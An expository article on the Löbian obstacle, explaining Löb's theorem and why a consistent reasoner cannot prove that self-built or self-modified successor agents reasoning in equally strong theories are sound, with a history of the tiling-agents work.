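# The self-trust problem for reasoners that build autonomous robots, and Löb's theorem

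## The builder, its robots and the logic needed to describe them

The self-trust problem, studied in mathematical logic and the theory of artificial agents, arises when a reasoner designs other reasoners that will act without it and wants to prove in advance that whatever they conclude will be true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent reasoner can prove this about machines that accept all of its own mathematics. AI safety researchers took up the problem because a program that rewrites its own code has to judge its next version in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

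Suppose a builder has to keep a tunnel open on a distant moon but cannot go there, so it sends robots. Nobody can write instructions for every case they will meet. If a prop cracks, for example, the robot on the spot has to work out whether the remaining props will carry the load while it replaces the broken one. The builder cannot check all such deductions in advance, but it can examine the assumptions the robot starts from and the steps of inference it allows itself. The builder wants to establish, once and before launch, that every conclusion the robot reaches in this way is true.

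A robot may build robots of its own, so "builder" is a role rather than a kind of machine. An AI system that replaces its own program is also a builder, and its robot runs on the same hardware. Sevilla Molina's *Löbstacle* (2016), a short wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a program that acts only when it can derive from its axioms that the action has a good outcome. Adding axioms would let the program derive more, but it must first assess the reasoner that would result. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study agents of the same type, which approve a change to themselves only if they find a proof that the change is, in a certain sense, safe. They expect such an agent to seek changes regularly but to leave most of its architecture alone most of the time.

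Engineers ordinarily trust a machine after testing it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), his announcement of the draft, Yudkowsky gives a reason to insist on proof instead. If each change carries its own independent chance of disaster, the chances accumulate over repeated changes. With a one per cent risk per change (a figure chosen here for illustration), the probability of getting through a hundred changes is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 per cent. By contrast, if a proof's axioms are true then so is its conclusion, however many steps lie between them. Yudkowsky restricts the argument to changes inside a computer chip, a highly deterministic environment, and concedes that the whole set-up is very far from how a realistic AI would work. In the tunnel, too, the robot's premises about rock and steel may be false, and a proof can't correct them. The builder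 needs to know whether the robot's reasoning will add errors of its own.

### Theories and proofs

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A computer must be able to tell whether a string of symbols is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. The builder reasons in a theory called B, and the robot reasons in a theory called R. A proof in R is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom of R or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. If such a list ends in the sentence φ, then φ is a theorem of R, and we say that R proves φ, written R ⊢ φ. Finding a proof can take centuries, but checking one is routine work that doesn't require understanding what the sentences mean.

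The most important theory here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary. The number 1 is written S0, and 2 is written SS0. The two axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). They are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. The second axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), the first gives S0 + 0 = S0, and substitution gives S0 + S0 = SS0.

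PA has similar axioms for multiplication, and axioms which ensure that 0 is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. It also has induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction is a schema, a pattern that yields one axiom for each property the language can express. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a computer can still recognise each one by its form.

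Both B and R will contain PA from here on, because PA is strong enough to describe proofs and the builder has to reason about the robot's proofs before the robot has found any. A tunnel robot will also need axioms about props and pumps.

### Provability as a sentence of arithmetic

PA's sentences are only about numbers, so a proof must be encoded as a number before PA can describe it. Kurt Gödel showed how to do this in 1931. Each symbol gets a code, for instance 1 for "0", 2 for "S" and 3 for "=". The sentence "0 = 0" then has the codes 1, 3, 1. Using these as exponents on the first three primes and multiplying the results gives 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. Factorising 270 recovers the sentence. A proof is a list of sentences, so it can be written as a list of numbers, and the same method turns that list into a single number.

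A computer can check by calculation whether a number p codes a proof of φ in R, and PA can express every such calculation. The arithmetical sentence □_R φ means that some number codes a proof of φ in R or, more briefly, "there is a proof of φ in R".

R ⊢ φ is a statement about the theory R, made from outside it, while □_R φ is a sentence in the language of arithmetic, which the builder can use in its own proofs. The two are easy to confuse, and commenters on *AI reflection problem*, a 2011 LessWrong post, had to separate them more than once. One commenter also pointed out that it matters a great deal whether a claim concerns a single proof or all proofs. For any particular number t, PA proves "if t codes a PA-proof of φ, then φ". Either t does code such a proof, in which case PA proves φ, or it does not, in which case PA can show this by calculation. The builder, however, has to approve the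 robot before any particular t exists, so it needs the claim for all t at once, □_R φ → φ, which checking individual cases cannot establish.

Most of the later arguments use three facts about □_R, called the derivability conditions. They hold for every R that contains PA and for all sentences φ and ψ.

- **D1.** If R ⊢ φ, then R ⊢ □_R φ. Whoever holds a proof of φ can compute its code number, and R confirms by calculation that this number passes the check. PA proves that 1 + 1 = 2, so PA also proves that PA proves it.
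- **D2.** R ⊢ □_R(φ → ψ) → (□_R φ → □_R ψ). Given a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, write one after the other, add ψ as a last line, and the result is a proof of ψ. R contains enough arithmetic to verify that this always works.
- **D3.** R ⊢ □_R φ → □_R □_R φ. The justification of D1 is so elementary that R can carry it out itself, for proofs in general.

D1 also works across theories. If the robot's theory R proves φ, the builder's theory B proves □_R φ, because B contains the arithmetic needed for the same calculation. D1 does not mean that R proves φ → □_R φ, the statement that φ is provable if true. For many sentences φ, R does not prove this. None of the conditions lets the builder infer φ from □_R φ, which is the inference it wants to make.

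### Consistency, truth and soundness

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Logicians write ⊥ for a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = S0 in arithmetic. The sentence "R is consistent", written Con(R), is then "not □_R ⊥". An inconsistent theory is useless to a robot because in ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. The robot could prove both that taking the prop away is safe and that it is not safe.

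A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds of the standard numbers, the ones reached by counting up from 0. "Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" is either true or false in this sense, although nobody has proved or refuted it. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound theory is also consistent, because it cannot prove the false sentence 0 = S0.

A consistent theory can still be unsound, and the standard example comes from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that if R contains PA and is consistent, then R does not prove Con(R). Nearly all mathematicians take PA to be consistent, and if it is, PA does not prove Con(PA). Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore gives a consistent theory, because if the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA would prove its own consistency. But the enlarged theory is unsound, since the new axiom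 is false.

Suppose that a robot has this theory, and that a computer in the tunnel goes through all the proofs of PA in order and will start the pumps if it finds a contradiction. The robot proves that the pumps will start. It can also verify, for each step of the search, that no contradiction has turned up at that step, so it keeps waiting while the water rises. It never contradicts itself, even though its theory proves its own inconsistency, because a contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in any theory that extends PA. The theory therefore proves □_R ⊥ but does not prove ⊥. This means that checking a robot's theory for consistency is not enough. The builder needs the theory to be sound, which it can express in its own language only one sentence at a time, in the form "if R proves φ, then φ".

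The builder cannot always prove even that its robot's theory is consistent. Sevilla Molina considers a program that would add axioms to its own, so here R contains B. Any contradiction in B is then also a contradiction in R, and B can prove this. If B proved Con(R), it would therefore also prove Con(B), which Gödel's theorem forbids unless B is inconsistent. Sevilla Molina concludes that such a program will build only successors strictly weaker than itself. The argument does not fully support this, because it excludes only robots whose theory contains all of B, and a theory can lack part of B without being weaker than B. The stronger conclusion requires the builder to demand a proof of soundness instead of consistency.

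### From Henkin's question to the 2013 draft

Löb's theorem grew out of a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence that is equivalent, within the theory, to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether the theory proves a sentence equivalent to its own provability. The answer was not obvious, because such a sentence could be provable and so true, or unprovable and so false. Löb showed in 1955 that the theory does prove it. His argument showed, much more generally, that a theory containing PA proves "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ" only when it already proves φ.

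The link to artificial agents came through the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a general problem solver that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful (Schmidhuber, 2009). In October 2004 Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, raised a difficulty with this design on the mailing list SL4. He argued that to switch to a new proof-verifier, the machine must prove that if the verifier accepts P, then P. This seems to be the earliest statement of the problem for machines. In a reply on 19 October, Ames (2004) doubted that it was much of a problem. He wrote that people accept a reasonable level of doubt and move on, and that a machine in the real world ought to check its conclusions against that world anyway.

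Two other participants proposed repairs, and Yudkowsky (2004) replied two days later in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*. Ben Goertzel suggested proving only that whatever the new verifier accepts is either true or something the old verifier would have accepted. Wei Dai thought it enough to prove that the new verifier accepts exactly the same theorems as the old one, but faster. Yudkowsky answered that faster is not the same as better. If a machine's program keeps pressing a button that gives it an electric shock, doubling its speed gives it twice as many shocks. To count the speed-up as an improvement, the machine has to assume that its present reasoning works, and he did not know how to include that assumption without running into the theorems of Gödel and Löb.

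He sketched a possible solution. The machine would judge new verifiers by a separate test, which would ignore usefulness and check only whether the old verifier would also accept every proof they accept. But some parts of the machine would then have to stay fixed permanently, so it would no longer be fully self-modifying. He had not formalised the idea and warned that it might contain a catastrophic flaw. He was also not looking for a fix specific to the Gödel machine, which he used only to illustrate a deeper challenge.

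The question then received little attention until Yudkowsky spoke about it at the 2011 Singularity Summit. *AI reflection problem* is another LessWrong user's summary of that talk, and readers resumed the 2004 argument in the comments. Some thought that Dai had solved the problem. One objected that a machine following his proposal would have to choose actions that are good on the assumption that it is consistent. By this argument, the machine could justify copying its theorem prover, but not the decision rule that allowed it to do so. Another doubted that Löb's theorem was the main obstacle, because nobody had shown that a Gödel machine would ever find even one improvement to make. A commenter complained, with some justification, that people had to read seven-year-old mailing-list posts to learn about a supposedly critical open problem.

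In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012), Fallenstein reports a sharper form of the problem, which was the first question in Yudkowsky's talk on open problems: how can an AI, given Löb's theorem, replace itself with a better one that believes in as much mathematics as the original? Fallenstein tried a known trick on a toy version, a betting game against an opponent who picks a computer program and shows its source code. The first proof had a mistake, and a corrected attempt followed.

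The Singularity Institute, which soon afterwards became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), held a workshop from 11 to 18 November 2012. MIRI (2013) lists the four participants as Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász. Christiano arrived with an idea for a theory that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Yudkowsky writes in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that the group spent the week proving that one version of the idea after another could not work, and got its result a day after the workshop was due to end.

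At the same meeting, the four refined a separate piece of work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, and a workshop in April 2013 refined it further. It became the draft on tiling agents that MIRI announced on 6 June in *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013). A tiling agent makes decisions in a way that leads it to approve building agents very like itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem obstructs the most straightforward design of this kind, and they offered technical methods for avoiding the obstacle. The draft had not been reviewed when it appeared, and in the abstract they left open how agents that reason with probabilities should judge changes to themselves.

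## The two demands: reliable conclusions and readable proofs

The builder wants to rely on whatever its robot concludes, and it wants the robot to use what the builder has already proved. We can state both demands precisely in terms of the theories B and R.

The soundness demand is that B proves □_R φ → φ for every sentence φ. The builder can then show in its own theory, before launch, that if R proves φ, then φ holds. The expressiveness demand is that R proves every theorem of B, so the robot can use any of the builder's results.

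A builder can satisfy either demand alone. Let B be Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms for most of mathematics, and let R be PA. ZF can define the set of natural numbers and what it means for a sentence of arithmetic to be true of them. It proves that PA's axioms are true and that its rules of inference preserve truth, and therefore that every theorem of PA is true. A builder that reasons in ZF thus satisfies the soundness demand for a PA robot. But ZF also proves facts about numbers that PA does not, so the robot cannot prove some of the builder's results. If B and R are both PA, the expressiveness demand holds trivially, but the soundness demand fails. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent builder can satisfy both.

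### A robot that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft gives the robot a goal G, a list of possible actions, and one rule. The robot does an action b only after finding a proof in R that doing b achieves G. If we also write b for the sentence "the robot does b", the robot needs a proof of b → G. The builder wrote the program, so it knows that the robot obeys this rule, but it does not know which proofs the robot will find.

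The robot may find none, and then it does nothing. The rule offers no protection in that case, because it restricts only the robot's actions. The draft therefore assumes a default outcome, N, in which nothing important changes if the robot does nothing. This assumption is reasonable for a robot waiting in a stable tunnel, but not for one standing under a cracking prop.

Before launch, the builder wants to prove that the outcome will be either N or G. The argument has four steps.

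1. The builder inspects the robot's code. It finds that the motors get power only after a proof checker has accepted a proof of b → G, so B proves b → □_R(b → G) for every action b on the list.
2. B proves □_R(b → G) → (b → G). If R proves that b achieves G, then b does achieve G.
3. Suppose the robot does b. Step 1 gives □_R(b → G), and step 2 turns this into b → G. Since the robot does b, G follows.
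4. If the robot does nothing, the outcome is N by assumption.

Steps 1 and 4 concern the program and its surroundings, and step 3 is elementary logic. Step 2 is an instance of the soundness schema, with b → G in place of φ. A builder that cannot prove step 2 knows only that the robot will have found a proof before it acts, not that the action will work.

A small game, adapted from the draft, shows how much depends on step 2. The robot can write a natural number in each of two registers, or memory cells. It earns 20 dollars if the numbers have a sum of 8 and a product of 12, earns 0 dollars if it writes nothing, and loses 1,000 dollars if it writes any other pair. The winning numbers solve t² − 8t + 12 = 0, which factorises as (t − 2)(t − 6) = 0, so the robot should write 2 and 6, in either order.

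Let W(m, n) stand for "m + n = 8 and m × n = 12". The robot writes m and n only after finding a proof of W(m, n) in R. Any R that contains PA proves W(2, 6) by calculation, so a long enough search will find a proof. The builder can prove from the robot's code that if the robot writes m and n, then □_R W(m, n). If the builder can also prove □_R W(m, n) → W(m, n), it concludes that the robot earns 20 dollars if it writes anything and 0 dollars otherwise, so launching it cannot lose money.

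Without that second proof, the argument does not rule out losing 1,000 dollars. If R is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including W(1, 1), so a robot that used R could write 1 and 1 and lose the money without breaking its rule. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from this danger that a proof-based agent must prove that its successor's theory is consistent.

The builder does not know which pair the robot will write, so it needs one theorem that covers all m and n rather than a separate theorem for each pair. Fallenstein and Soares state their soundness assumption in this form, with "for every number n" inside the theorem.

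The payoff of 0 dollars corresponds to N. If doing nothing also cost 1,000 dollars, the builder would have to prove that the robot finds a winning pair in time. Soundness would not help with that, because the search through a sound theory's proofs can still be too slow.

Fallenstein and Soares build the default into the agent itself, which has a fallback action for every observation it might make. The fallback can be "do nothing", which they consider at least unlikely to destroy the world. A component called the suggester tries to find a better action. It submits an action with a proof that its expected utility (the average payoff, weighted by probability) is at least that of the fallback. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof passes the check, and the fallback action otherwise. Nobody has to trust the suggester, which may be a very clever program that its designers do not fully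 understand.

This design replaces the fixed goal G with a comparison and allows for uncertainty about the environment, but it still needs step 2. An agent considering handing over to a successor of the same design can inspect the successor's code and prove that it will either fall back or have a proof that its action is at least as good. But to conclude that the action is at least as good, the agent has to assume that what the successor's theory proves is true.

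### Weaker claims about the robot's theory

The register game uses the soundness schema only for sentences of the form W(m, n), and the general argument uses it only for sentences of the form b → G. A builder could therefore try to prove only that if R proves "b achieves G", then b achieves G. This narrower claim is enough for a robot with one fixed goal. The full schema also covers goals that the builder has not thought of, and facts that the robot discovers and reports for others to use.

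Another candidate is Con(R). Fallenstein and Soares derive it from the full schema by substituting 0 = 1 for φ. The schema then gives "if R proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and since 0 = 1 is false, R does not prove it.

In the register game, the builder needs only the consistency of R, because B can prove that Con(R) is equivalent to the narrower claim. If R were inconsistent, it would prove W(1, 1), which is false because 1 + 1 is not 8, so the narrower claim would fail. Conversely, suppose that R is consistent and proves W(m, n). If W(m, n) were false, R could refute it by calculation and would be inconsistent, so W(m, n) is true.

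The same reasoning works for any claim that every number passes a certain computable test. If R proves such a claim and some number fails the test, R also proves, by calculation, that this number fails, so R is inconsistent. "No prop will ever carry more than its limit" has this form if the builder can model the tunnel's future as a step-by-step computation. "The pumps will start at some point" does not, and the robot that waited by the pumps while the water rose had a consistent theory that proved it. So a builder that has proved only Con(R) can rely on the robot's conclusion that a disaster will never happen, but not on its conclusion that help will eventually arrive.

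The builder ultimately wants to prove the plain statement that whatever the robot does will achieve G, and the schema is a means of proving it. If the builder could prove that statement another way, it would not have to claim anything about R's soundness. Some proposed ways around Löb's theorem change the action rule for this reason.

People often believe that a theory is sound without having a proof of its soundness in that theory. Fallenstein and Soares first justify their own design this way, arguing that if we believe the theorems of the agent's theory are true, we believe the agent does at least as well as its fallback. They then want the agent to justify a successor by the same argument, written as a formal proof. A human designer who is confident in ZF has a good reason to switch the agent on, but the agent cannot use that confidence as a step in a proof.

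*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, disputes that this matters. It argues that an agent that applies its logic with any confidence must already believe, from outside the logic, that the logic's conclusions are true. That belief would cover a proof from any source, including another agent, so the obstacle would disappear. The premise is plausible, since an agent that doubted all its own theorems would have no reason to act on them. But the action rule lets the builder launch the robot only on the basis of a theorem of B. If the belief stays outside B, step 2 is still missing. If the builder adds the belief to B as an axiom, it is then reasoning in a stronger theory that it has no proof is sound. The post's solution therefore needs a different rule, one that lets the builder act on something other than a proof, and that rule needs its own justification.

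Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) needed such an addition in working software. They used HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), and relied on an earlier proof, carried out within HOL, that HOL is sound. That proof unavoidably rests on an extra assumption, which they reduced to a large-cardinal assumption, the claim that an infinite set of a certain enormous size exists. Many set theorists accept such assumptions, but a builder that uses one relies on more than the theory whose soundness it set out to prove.

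*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust much more loosely. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. This definition is relative to a particular set of possible modifications, so a builder could trust an unsound robot simply because none of the available modifications would improve it. The soundness demand is stricter because it requires the robot's conclusions to be true, regardless of what the builder could change.

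### Why the builder cannot check each conclusion

No schema is needed for a single finished proof, because PA proves the soundness claim for each particular proof. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) calls this explicit reflection. If B contains R, a builder that receives one of the robot's proofs can check it and reuse it as its own. The builder could require the robot to send it every proof and wait for approval.

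Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes an arrangement of this kind, in which the builder forbids the second agent to act and uses it only as a theorem-proving assistant. Weaver distinguishes accepting another agent's judgement that a particular action is permissible from affirming that every such judgement it might make is correct. The builder can accept an assistant's judgements case by case, but a robot that acts alone requires the general affirmation.

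But if a robot in the tunnel has to send a proof and wait for a reply, the roof may collapse before the reply arrives. The arrangement is even less useful to an AI that replaces its own program, because the old version no longer exists to approve anything once the new one runs.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft requires that a builder be able to approve a robot without predicting its particular actions. This requirement, the Vingean principle, is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Fallenstein and Soares justify it in their 2015 report *Vingean Reflection* by pointing out that an agent that could predict its smarter successors in detail would already be as smart as they are. *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, adds that an agent cannot rule out a bad decision by its successor just by modelling the successor's decisions, unless the successor is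 in some sense less intelligent than the agent.

Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Vingean reflection* illustrates the principle with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make. If they had, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they had studied how the program searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would reason effectively towards that end. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to a single mind. A chess player who decides to think for another minute cannot know in advance what the thoughts will be, but expects them to help win the game.

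In the formal argument, the Vingean principle restricts how the builder may mention the robot's actions. The builder may prove that, for every action b, the motors carry out b only after a proof of b → G, but it may not rely on having worked out which action the robot will take. The register game is easy enough that the builder could solve it without the robot. However, the argument never uses the solution, and it would work the same way if the builder had no idea how to meet the winning condition.

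Demski and colleagues show what goes wrong when a theory doesn't follow the principle. They consider an agent that uses one enormous calculation to choose a complete policy, which specifies an action for every observation it could make. Given a fairness assumption about the environment, they prove in a few lines that this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. They call the result not very satisfying. The agent makes only one decision, so no earlier version of it has to trust a later one, and building a powerful agent that settles everything at the start isn't feasible.

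The Vingean principle does not by itself require proofs. Deep Blue's programmers had an abstract, well-supported belief that it would play well, but no theorem. Fallenstein and Soares doubt that real agents will ever base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because in 2015 proofs seemed the best available formal model of reasoning about an agent without simulating it. In their view, the usual model of rational choice, in which an agent calculates the expected utility of each option, did not reflect the Vingean principle.

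### Checking a proof and accepting its conclusion

The expressiveness demand concerns proofs that the builder hands to the robot. Checking a proof is only calculation, so D1 also applies in this direction. If B proves φ, then even a weak R proves □_B φ, however strong B is. The expressiveness demand also requires R to prove φ itself.

Suppose the builder reasons in ZF and the robot reasons in PA. The computer in the tunnel that searches for a contradiction in PA now controls a steel gate, which it will drop if the search succeeds. The robot has to lay a permanent cable beneath the gate, and its goal includes keeping the cable intact. The builder can prove in ZF that the search never halts, because ZF proves that all of PA's theorems are true and that a contradiction is not true. The builder leaves this proof in the robot's memory.

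The robot checks every line of the proof and finds no errors. PA therefore proves □_ZF Con(PA), "there is a ZF-proof that PA is consistent". But to lay the cable, the robot needs Con(PA) itself, which PA does not prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The robot can calculate that the gate stays up for the first thousand or million steps of the search, but it can't prove that the gate stays up forever. Under the action rule, it therefore doesn't lay the cable, even though it has a correct proof that the job is safe.

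The missing inference is from □_ZF Con(PA) to Con(PA). It has the same form as step 2 of the builder's argument, but with the roles exchanged, so the robot now has to get from "the builder's theory proves it" to "it is true". PA cannot prove even this one instance. If PA proved □_ZF Con(PA) → Con(PA), the checked proof would let PA prove Con(PA) too, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

The robot can accept ZF's theorems without a proof that ZF is sound if R contains ZF, because it can then repeat the builder's proof as its own. If R proved the soundness schema for B, it would do more than the expressiveness demand requires. R would contain B, because it could check any B-proof and apply the schema to the conclusion, and it would also prove that B is consistent, which B itself does not prove if B is consistent.

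A builder has several reasons to want R to contain B. Otherwise, the robot would have to rederive the builder's past results or do without them, and the gate shows that rederiving them may be impossible. The robot may also become a builder and have to judge its own robots with whatever mathematics it received. For an AI that edits its own program, the demand is close to common sense. Someone who improves a program's repair scheduler would not expect to remove axioms from the part that does mathematics. Fallenstein and Soares likewise want their agent to be able to keep its current theory when it makes a minor change.

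Before launch, the builder could instead add Con(PA) to the robot's axioms, along with any other theorems of ZF that seem likely to be useful. The robot could then lay the cable. But this covers only the theorems the builder thought to include, and predicting which theorems the robot will need is as hard for the builder as predicting what the robot will do.

Or the builder could give the robot a general rule to accept any sentence about numbers once it has checked a ZF-proof of that sentence. The robot can follow this rule mechanically and use everything that ZF proves about numbers. But the rule is now part of R, so R proves exactly the same arithmetic sentences as ZF. Sevilla Molina's argument from Gödel's theorem then applies, and the builder can no longer prove even Con(R) unless ZF is inconsistent.

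## Why Löb's theorem rules out both demands together

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs. For any theory R that contains PA and any sentence φ in R's language, if R ⊢ □_R φ → φ, then R ⊢ φ.

If R proves a sentence φ, it trivially proves □_R φ → φ as well, because an implication holds whenever its conclusion does. For example, PA proves 1 + 1 = 2, so it also proves "if PA proves 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 = 2". The result is more surprising for sentences that R does not prove. If PA is consistent, it does not prove 1 + 1 = 3, and by Löb's theorem it does not prove "if PA proves 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3" either, even though anyone who relies on PA takes that implication for granted.

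### A sentence about its own provability

The proof needs a sentence L that R can prove equivalent to "if R proves L, then φ". L cannot simply contain its own code number, because the code of a sentence is larger than any number written out in it. It has to describe itself indirectly. Consider a formula F with a gap marked x:

F(x): If R proves the sentence that results from putting the number x into the gap of formula number x, then φ.

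F has its own code number, f. Let L be F(f), the sentence made by putting f into the gap of F. L is about the sentence made by putting f into the gap of formula number f. But formula number f is F, so that sentence is L itself. R can compute the substitution, so it proves L ↔ (□_R L → φ). Logicians call the general method the diagonal lemma.

*The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, introduces Löb's proof with a joke argument that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa ...". Assume that S is true. Then what S states holds, and since S is true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

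The argument, known as Curry's paradox, works for any conclusion in place of Santa Claus. It cannot be carried out in PA, because PA's language cannot express "is true" for its own sentences. But the language can express "is provable", and Löb's proof is Curry's argument with "is provable" in place of "is true". Curry's argument uses the fact that if a sentence is true, then what it states holds. Drawing the same conclusion from a sentence's being provable in R is not automatically justified within R, so Löb's theorem takes this step as its assumption.

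### The proof, line by line

Suppose that R ⊢ □_R φ → φ. In the proof, □ is short for □_R. R proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → φ), which is one half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), by D1 from line 2.
4. □L → □(□L → φ), by D2 from line 3.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), by D2 from line 4.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by assumption.
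9. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, because line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
11. □L, by D1 from line 10.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every sentence φ and show that anyone with a proof of L could turn it into a proof of φ. Only line 8 expresses any trust in R, and with it the rest follows in four short steps.

The theorem also settles Henkin's question of whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. For such a sentence H, R proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H.

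### Gödel's theorem as a special case

Now let φ be the contradiction ⊥. The assumption of Löb's theorem is then that R proves □_R ⊥ → ⊥. Since "if A, then a contradiction" means the same as "not A", this formula is equivalent to "not □_R ⊥", which is Con(R). So if R proves Con(R), then R proves ⊥, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose R proves □_R φ → φ, and let R′ be R with the extra axiom "not φ". Then R′ proves that R does not prove φ. But if R does not prove φ, adding "not φ" to R cannot produce a contradiction. This argument can be formalized in R′, so R′ proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's theorem, is inconsistent. Since R and "not φ" are therefore contradictory together, R proves φ.

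A theory's proof of its own consistency would give little reason to trust the theory anyway. *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The chapter attributes the importance of Gödel's theorem to its consequences for what one theory can prove about another, which is the builder's situation.

### Why the demands conflict

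Suppose that the builder satisfies both the soundness demand and the expressiveness demand.

1. By the soundness demand, B proves □_R φ → φ for every sentence φ.
2. By the expressiveness demand, R proves every theorem of B, so R also proves □_R φ → φ for every φ.
3. By Löb's theorem, R proves every φ, including ⊥.
4. The proof of ⊥ in R is a finite list of lines that B can check by calculation, so B proves □_R ⊥.
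5. B also proves □_R ⊥ → ⊥, by step 1 with ⊥ in place of φ. So B proves ⊥.

The builder's trust thus makes the robot's theory inconsistent, and the builder's own theory along with it. Substituting ⊥ for φ in the twelve lines above and inserting the builder's proof of line 8 gives an explicit derivation of the contradiction.

In the simplest case, R and B are the same theory, as when a program rewrites its planner but not its mathematics. The soundness demand then requires B to prove its own soundness. In LessWrong's wiki entry *Tiling Agents*, all the agents share the same axioms, and an agent trusts those it generates if it can prove that their conclusions will be true. Giving the robot more axioms than the builder doesn't help, because steps 1 to 5 apply to any R that contains B.

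Sevilla Molina's argument showed that a consistent builder cannot prove even Con(R) if R contains B. The same conflict arises if B proves Con(R) and R accepts that theorem, even if R lacks all of B's other results. By Gödel's theorem, R then proves ⊥. B can check that proof, so B proves □_R ⊥ as well as Con(R), and is therefore inconsistent.

The builder could add Con(R) to the robot's axioms, but the robot would then have a new theory, R plus Con(R), and the added axiom would be about R. If R is sound, so is the new theory. But the builder's proof covered R, so the builder now needs another proof for the new theory.

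### What "weaker" means

Even if the builder drops the expressiveness demand, the soundness demand makes R strictly weaker than B, provided B is consistent. Suppose R proves φ. B can check the proof, so B proves □_R φ, and by the soundness demand it concludes φ. Every theorem of R is therefore a theorem of B. If B is consistent, R is too, since B would otherwise prove ⊥ as in step 5. A consistent R cannot prove Con(R), but B does, so B has a theorem that R lacks.

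A builder can prove that a robot's theory is consistent even when the theory is wrong. The robot that waits by the pumps while the water rises uses PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". A builder whose theory is PA plus Con(PA) can prove that this robot's theory is consistent, by the earlier argument from Gödel's second theorem. But the robot proves a sentence that the builder refutes, so neither theory contains the other. The soundness demand rules out this robot because its theory proves a false sentence.

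A theory is "weaker" only in the sense that it proves fewer theorems. A robot with a weaker theory can still have a faster processor and a better search algorithm than its builder, and it may find in an hour a proof that the builder would not find in a century. A weaker theory also doesn't prove more false statements. PA's theorems are true even though PA cannot prove its own soundness and ZF can. The disadvantage is that the robot cannot prove some theorems that its builder can, such as Con(PA) in the case of the robot that had to lay a cable under the gate.

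*The Unprovability of Consistency* includes an exercise on why a consistency proof for a set theory, carried out in a stronger theory, would hardly reassure someone who doubts the set theory. The same is true of the builder's proof, since anyone who doubts R has at least as much reason to doubt B, which contains R. A builder that proves the soundness schema learns that if its own reasoning is correct, so is the robot's. That is still useful, because the builder wanted to know whether the robot would add errors of its own.

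### Trusting only claims about safety

For a robot with one fixed goal G, the builder needs only the instances □_R(b → G) → (b → G) of the soundness schema. The conflict still arises for each sentence b → G that these instances cover, because Löb's theorem applies to one sentence at a time.

Suppose B proves these instances and R contains B. Then R also proves each instance, and by Löb's theorem it proves b → G for every b on the list. If the list includes "replace the cracked prop" and "remove all the props", R proves that either would keep the tunnel open. The robot acts only on a proof that its action achieves G, but it can now find such a proof for every action on the list, so the rule no longer excludes any of them. B can check R's proofs and, by the same instances, also proves that every action on the list achieves G.

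Whether R is also inconsistent depends on what else it proves. In the register game, R can refute by calculation the claim that 1 and 1 are winning numbers, so a proof of that claim produces a contradiction, from which R can prove any statement. A tunnel robot that knows little about rock might be unable to refute the claim about the props, so it could bring the roof down even though its theory is consistent.

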